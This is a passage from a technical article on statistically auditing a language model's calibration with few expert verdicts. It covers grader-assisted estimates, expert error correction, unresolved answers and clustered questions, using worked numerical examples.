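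The auditor doesn't know the best $\lambda$, and estimating it from the same verdicts introduces a small bias. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest fixing it at 1 or 0.5. With the invented grader, $\lambda = 1$ makes 100 audits worth about 180, and $\lambda = 0.5$ makes them worth about 177. The lower value is safer if the grader might be poor. If the grader's residuals are as variable as the expert's but unrelated to them, 100 audits are worth only 50 with $\lambda = 1$ and 80 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

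Real automatic graders may help very little. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* estimated how often people preferred a model's responses, using 100 human labels. The estimate from expert labels alone had a mean squared error of 0.0014, but adding raw automatic scores with full weight raised it to 0.495. Recalibrating the scores first prevented this increase, but the final estimate was only 2.4% better than the one from labels alone.

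Choi and colleagues examined a different correction, which uses expert labels to estimate how often a grader accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then calculates what accuracy of the target model would produce the grader's overall pass rate. Even under idealised assumptions, this needed fewer expert labels than a direct audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of target model and grader on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet the correction needed four times as many labels as a direct audit.

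Their result doesn't rule out using fewer labels with prediction-powered inference, which uses them more efficiently. For the invented grader, 100 labels are worth 159 under Choi and colleagues' formula when estimating accuracy. They are worth 213 with the prediction-powered estimate at the best $\lambda$, because each verdict also provides direct evidence about the model's accuracy.

Several graders may predict the expert better than one. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), combining all the graders and recalibrating the result usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate few. But the smallest of the four datasets had 350 labelled comparisons, half of which were used for fitting. An audit of 100 would provide fewer verdicts for fitting.

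Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine automatic predictions with active testing. They select answers in proportion to the part of the expected residual that the grader doesn't explain, so the expert mostly checks answers where the grader is likely to disagree with them. In their regression and image experiments, this method gave lower errors than standard active testing. But with $\lambda = 1$, it was no better than random sampling on one of the two image datasets.

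An auditor can also replace some of the automatic grades with expert verdicts. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) first uses inverse-weighted expert labels to estimate an upper limit on the automatic labels' error. The expert then labels enough of the items the program is most uncertain about to keep the error rate of the whole dataset below a chosen limit with high probability. If at most 2% of the final labels are wrong, the overall gap computed from them is off by at most 0.02. The number of expert labels isn't fixed in advance and may be much larger than 100.

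### Extending the correction to calibration error

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the correction to any estimator that behaves like an average in large samples. The paper applies it to error rates and to a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, but not to calibration error. Neither the binned squared error nor the absolute error behaves this way near perfect calibration.

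When there are only a few confidence values, an auditor can instead correct the accuracy within each group and then debias the squared gaps using the new, smaller variances. If the correlation were 0.7 within every group of the running pool, the standard deviation of the debiased squared error would fall from 0.0074 to about 0.0047, which is still slightly larger than the true squared error of 0.0044. The auditor would also have to fix $\lambda$ for each group in advance, since groups B and C have too few verdicts to estimate it well.

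Two recent papers come closer to estimating calibration error itself from incomplete labels. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) uses a kernel method to estimate calibration error on unlabelled examples from actively selected labels. It bounds the resulting error, but it aims to choose further training examples, not to report a model's calibration.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) estimates the largest calibration error over many subgroups when ordinary labels are unavailable, for instance by combining a sample of known positive cases with an unlabelled sample. It corrects the averages used to compute the calibration error and bounds their sampling error. An auditor could correct for a grader's errors in a similar way, but would first have to estimate the grader's error rates from the expert's verdicts, which would add uncertainty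 to the calibration error estimate.

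## Expert mistakes, unresolved answers and related questions

The methods so far assume that the expert is always right, can judge every answer, and gives independent verdicts. Real audits can violate all three assumptions. Expert mistakes tend to make a good model look overconfident, unresolved answers add uncertainty that more audits can't remove, and 100 verdicts on related questions provide less information than 100 independent ones.

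### How expert mistakes shift the curve

Suppose the expert gives the wrong verdict on a share $e$ of answers, regardless of whether the answer is correct. At a true accuracy of $a$, the observed accuracy is then on average

$$a' = (1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a) = a - e\,(2a-1).$$

With an expert error rate of 5%, a true accuracy of 0.95 is measured as 0.905, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by 4.5 percentage points. Out of 100 such answers, 95 are correct and five are wrong. On average, the expert rejects 4.75 of the correct answers and accepts 0.25 of the wrong ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel at an accuracy of 0.5. Above that, the shift grows with accuracy, so in a good model it is largest for the answers with the highest confidence.

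In the running pool, a 5% error rate would raise the apparent $E_1$ from 0.0625 to 0.092 and double the apparent squared error, from 0.0044 to 0.0089. Auditing more answers would not reduce this bias.

Experts may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If they reject a share $s$ of correct answers and accept a share $f$ of wrong ones, observed accuracy is $f + (1-s-f)\,a$. This is too low when true accuracy $a$ is above $f/(s+f)$ and too high when it is below. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example with $s = 0.1$ and $f = 0.3$, where observed accuracy switches from too high to too low at a true accuracy of 0.75.

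### Double-marking and measured disagreement

To estimate $e$, the auditor can ask a second expert to judge some of the same answers without seeing the first verdicts. If both experts make independent mistakes at the same rate, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$d = 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

Two recent projects measured such disagreement on difficult material. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, several graders independently judged solutions to 43 questions and agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked scientists to judge individual criticisms from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct for 85.8% of 908 items. Judging a criticism differs from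 judging a model's answer, but it needs similar expertise.

| Source of error rate | Disagreement | Implied error rate | Observed accuracy when true accuracy is 0.95 | Apparent overconfidence of a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMProofBench | 6.3% | 3.3% | 0.921 | 0.023 |
| Invented rate | 9.5% | 5.0% | 0.905 | 0.036 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14.2% | 7.7% | 0.881 | 0.055 |

The last column is calculated with the confidences of the running pool. At the highest measured rate of expert mistakes, these mistakes alone would make a calibrated model look almost as overconfident as the model in the running example actually is.

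The implied rates are based on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally common, which may be wrong. In *IMProofBench*, the second grader sometimes rejected a solution because they didn't know that a result it cited existed.

An answer key can be less reliable than an expert. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of its public answers. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure is about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

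A wrong key usually rejects correct answers and rarely accepts wrong ones, since the model's wrong answer would have to match the key's. If all of the 15.4% were errors in the key, a model that was right 95% of the time would appear to be right about 80% of the time. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repaired many of the benchmark's flawed questions and answers. GPT-5.2's measured accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points. Some of this improvement may have come from clearer questions rather than corrected answers.

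### What a correction costs

If the auditor knows $e$, reversing the formula gives the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{a'-e}{1-2e}.$$

If the expert in the running audit had an error rate of 5%, the corrected accuracy would be 0.833 instead of 0.80, and the overall gap would fall from 0.06 to 0.027. Group A's accuracy would rise from 0.917 to 0.963, above its stated confidence.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, apply the same correction to each verdict before binning. With $e = 0.05$, a "correct" verdict counts as 1.056 and an "incorrect" one as −0.056. The average error rate in each bin is enough, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, so the auditor doesn't need to know which verdicts are mistaken.

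The correction removes the bias from each bin's accuracy but increases the noise. Even when $e$ is known exactly, the standard error of the overall gap grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, here from 0.038 to 0.042. At an error rate of 15%, the variance doubles. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general factor for the variance as $1/(1-s-f)^2$, so less reliable verdicts make the correction less precise. The binned ECE is also still biased upward. In a simulation by Hanada and Futami with 8,000 answers and three markers per answer, the corrected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model averaged 0.013.

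Estimating $e$ adds more uncertainty, because disagreements are rare. With 30 double-marked answers and a true error rate of 5%, the auditor would expect about three disagreements, and the estimate of $e$ would have a standard error of 0.03. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would require about 265 double-marked answers.

With a fixed budget, each second verdict also means one fewer new answer audited. In the running pool, suppose the auditor collects 100 verdicts and uses 25 of them for double-marking. The corrected gap has a root-mean-square error of about 0.053, compared with 0.050, including the bias, for 100 single verdicts without correction. With 300 verdicts, 75 of them used for double-marking, the corrected gap has the smaller error, about 0.030 compared with 0.038. In an audit of 100 verdicts, double-marking is therefore more useful for detecting unreliable verdicts than for correcting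 the estimate.

Estimating $s$ and $f$ separately takes more information. Hanada and Futami show that two experts are enough if the auditor divides the answers into a low-confidence and a high-confidence group. In each group, the auditor observes how often each expert accepts an answer and how often both do. These six frequencies determine six unknowns, which are each expert's two error rates and each group's true accuracy. Three experts are enough without grouping. But the smallest sample in Hanada and Futami's simulations was 500 answers, so an audit of 100 would give very rough estimates.

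The method assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent and that error rates don't depend on the model's confidence. Hiding the confidence from the experts makes the second assumption more plausible, since an expert who sees "99%" may be reluctant to reject the answer.

A simpler remedy is to ask a third expert whenever the first two disagree. If each expert is independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. This takes about 2.1 verdicts per answer, so 100 verdicts would cover about 48 answers.

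Recalibrating on uncorrected verdicts can also make calibration worse. Hanada and Futami recalibrated models that predict income, using verdicts from simulated annotators who made mistakes. Fitting to the annotators' average verdicts raised the true calibration error from 6.6 to 9.2 points, while fitting to corrected verdicts lowered it to 0.8.

### Mistakes that experts share with the model

Experts and models sometimes learn the same mistake, for example from an outdated textbook. The expert accepts the model's high-confidence wrong answers, which hides overconfidence instead of exaggerating it. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% but only 85% of its answers are correct. If the expert shares the misconception behind two thirds of the wrong answers, observed accuracy is 95% and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

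Double-marking can miss these mistakes, because two experts who trained on the same textbook will agree on them. If the correlation between their mistakes is $r$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)(1-r)$ of answers. With $e = 0.05$ and $r = 0.5$, the disagreement rate implies an error rate of only 2.4%. Correcting for that rate would also raise the estimated accuracy, which in this case is already too high.

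Direct evidence about human experts is scarce. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports a related pattern for an automatic grader built on the model o3. The grader misjudged 28.9% of o3's own solutions, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of solutions from two other sources. These errors included both overly harsh and overly generous marks, so they are only weak evidence of shared misconceptions.

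An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing a second expert with different training, or by asking experts to check claims against primary sources. The auditor can also plant some wrong answers based on common misconceptions. The share that the expert accepts is a direct estimate of $f$ for mistakes of that kind.

### Unresolved answers

Suppose the expert in the running audit can settle only 90 of the 100 answers and finds 75 of them correct. Accuracy in the full sample is 0.75 if the other ten are all wrong and 0.85 if they are all correct. In general, if a share $u$ is unresolved and the settled answers have accuracy $a_r$, then

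$$(1-u)\,a_r \;\le\; a \;\le\; (1-u)\,a_r + u.$$

This band always has width $u$, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains for missing outcomes in general. Auditing more answers doesn't narrow the band if the same share remains unresolved.

| Group | Confidence | Audited | Settled | Found correct | Accuracy if the rest are wrong | Accuracy if the rest are correct | Accuracy of settled answers |
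|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 60 | 58 | 54 | 0.900 | 0.933 | 0.931 |
| B | 0.80 | 25 | 22 | 15 | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.682 |
| C | 0.60 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 0.400 | 0.733 | 0.600 |

The estimated overall gap could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.11, and the binned ECE from 0.03 to 0.11. The ECE's lower limit is higher because groups A and B look overconfident even in the best case, and underconfidence in group C can't cancel that.

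Dropping the ten unresolved answers and weighting the groups by their shares of the pool gives a gap of 0.041. The complete running audit found 80 correct answers, so five of these ten were correct and the true gap was 0.06. Dropping them understated the model's overconfidence because they were wrong more often than the settled answers. If all ten had been correct but hard to verify, the gap would have been 0.01, and dropping them would have made the model look about four times as overconfident as it was.

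Asking the expert to guess doesn't solve the problem. Random guesses on ten answers would produce about five wrong verdicts, equivalent to a 5% error rate over the whole audit, and the auditor would no longer know which verdicts were doubtful.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too wide. An auditor can narrow such bounds with a weaker assumption than dropping unresolved answers requires. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that unresolved answers are correct no more often than settled ones with the same confidence. Under that assumption, the gap is between 0.041 and 0.11.

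A confidence interval also has to include sampling error. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses a method by Imbens and Manski that extends both ends of the band. Here the 95% interval extends each end by 1.645 standard errors rather than 1.96, because the true value can't be close to both ends at once. The interval runs from −0.05 to 0.17, compared with −0.01 to 0.13 for the complete audit. Resolving the ten answers would narrow it more than adding 300 audits would, if a tenth of the new audits also remained unresolved.

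Additional experts can sometimes settle an answer. During the review of *Humanity's Last Exam*, one reviewer sometimes confirmed an answer with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

### Questions that nobody can check

Good calibration on checkable questions is weak evidence of good calibration on uncheckable ones. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on both kinds and is right on 90% of the questions an expert can check. Without further assumptions, its accuracy on the others could be anything from 0% to 100%. There is also reason to expect a difference, because questions with established answers are more likely to appear in training data, and developers who train a model to give accurate confidences need questions whose answers they can check.

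Unresolved questions can also cluster in certain fields. Zhai and colleagues left 689 of the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* unresolved, which would give a band almost 28 points wide. Among the questions that failed their initial check, they judged more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine to be valid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they judged 30% or less to be valid, and most of the rest were uncertain rather than clearly invalid. An audit that dropped the unresolved questions would therefore represent mathematics, biology and medicine better than the benchmark as a whole.

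The auditor should state that the calibration error applies only to settled answers, and report the number of unresolved answers at each confidence level. Users have more reason to worry if most of the unresolved answers have high confidence.

### Related questions

Suppose an audit covers 20 source documents with five questions about each. If the model misunderstands a document, it may get all five answers wrong. The answers then provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. The design effect measures how much this raises the variance of an average:

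$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per document and $\rho$ is the intra-class correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines $\rho$ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters, which here are documents. For the overall gap, the relevant variance is that of the residuals $c_i-y_i$. With five answers per document and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is 1.8, so 100 audits provide about as much information as 56 independent ones. Confidence intervals become $\sqrt{1.8} \approx 1.34$ times as wide. If the running audit had this structure, its interval for the gap would be about −0.04 to 0.16.

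The effect can be much larger in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for related questions. The last column gives the correlation that each ratio implies if all clusters are the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
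| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM (the same mathematics questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

Uneven cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further. In the formula, $m$ should then be the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen answer, $\sum_k m_k^2/n$, where $m_k$ is the size of cluster $k$. If one document has 50 questions and 50 other documents have one each, this average is 25.5, although the mean number of questions per document is only about 2. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 100 audits give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

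Related questions don't always require an adjustment. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites research showing that the need to adjust for clustering depends on how the sample was drawn, not just on whether items are correlated. If the auditor draws individual answers at random from the whole pool and wants to describe only that pool, the ordinary formulas apply. The auditor needs the adjustment when selecting documents first or generalising to documents outside the pool.

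Auditing one question per document avoids the design effect but may waste the expert's time. Suppose an expert needs an hour to read a document and 15 minutes to judge each answer. In 45 hours, the expert can judge five answers on each of 20 documents, worth 56 independent verdicts, or one answer on each of 36 documents, worth 36. The best number per document is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{time per document}}{\text{time per answer}}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},$$

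which is four in this example.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the effective sample size is useful for planning, but that using it in a binomial interval is only an approximation. If 30 out of 30 answers are correct but come from six documents, using the effective sample size reduces the one-sided 95% lower limit on accuracy from 0.905 to about 0.84.

To calculate the standard error from the verdicts themselves, the auditor can use Miller's clustered formula. In a simple random sample of documents, where every answer has equal weight, it is approximately

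$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat G) = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_k\Bigl(\sum_{i\in k}(r_i-\bar r)\Bigr)^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of answer $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average residual. Adding the deviations within a document before squaring preserves their correlation. If all five answers deviate in the same direction, they contribute much more than five unrelated answers would.

By the same principle, the auditor bootstraps whole documents, drawing 20 with replacement and keeping all five verdicts for each one drawn. Resampling individual answers would separate answers from the same document and make the interval too narrow. For binned ECE and squared error, resampling by cluster still has the upward bias of the ordinary bootstrap.

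Twenty documents is a small sample for either method. *GYROval* reports that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, and that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.09, from the t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, partly compensates for this.

Related questions also affect the debiased squared error. If all five answers about a document fall in the same bin and $\rho = 0.2$, the usual correction removes only about 56% of the inflation. The pair form avoids this if the auditor averages only over pairs from different documents. For held-out recalibration, all the answers about a document should go into the same fold, because otherwise the function could be fitted to verdicts closely related to the ones used to test it.
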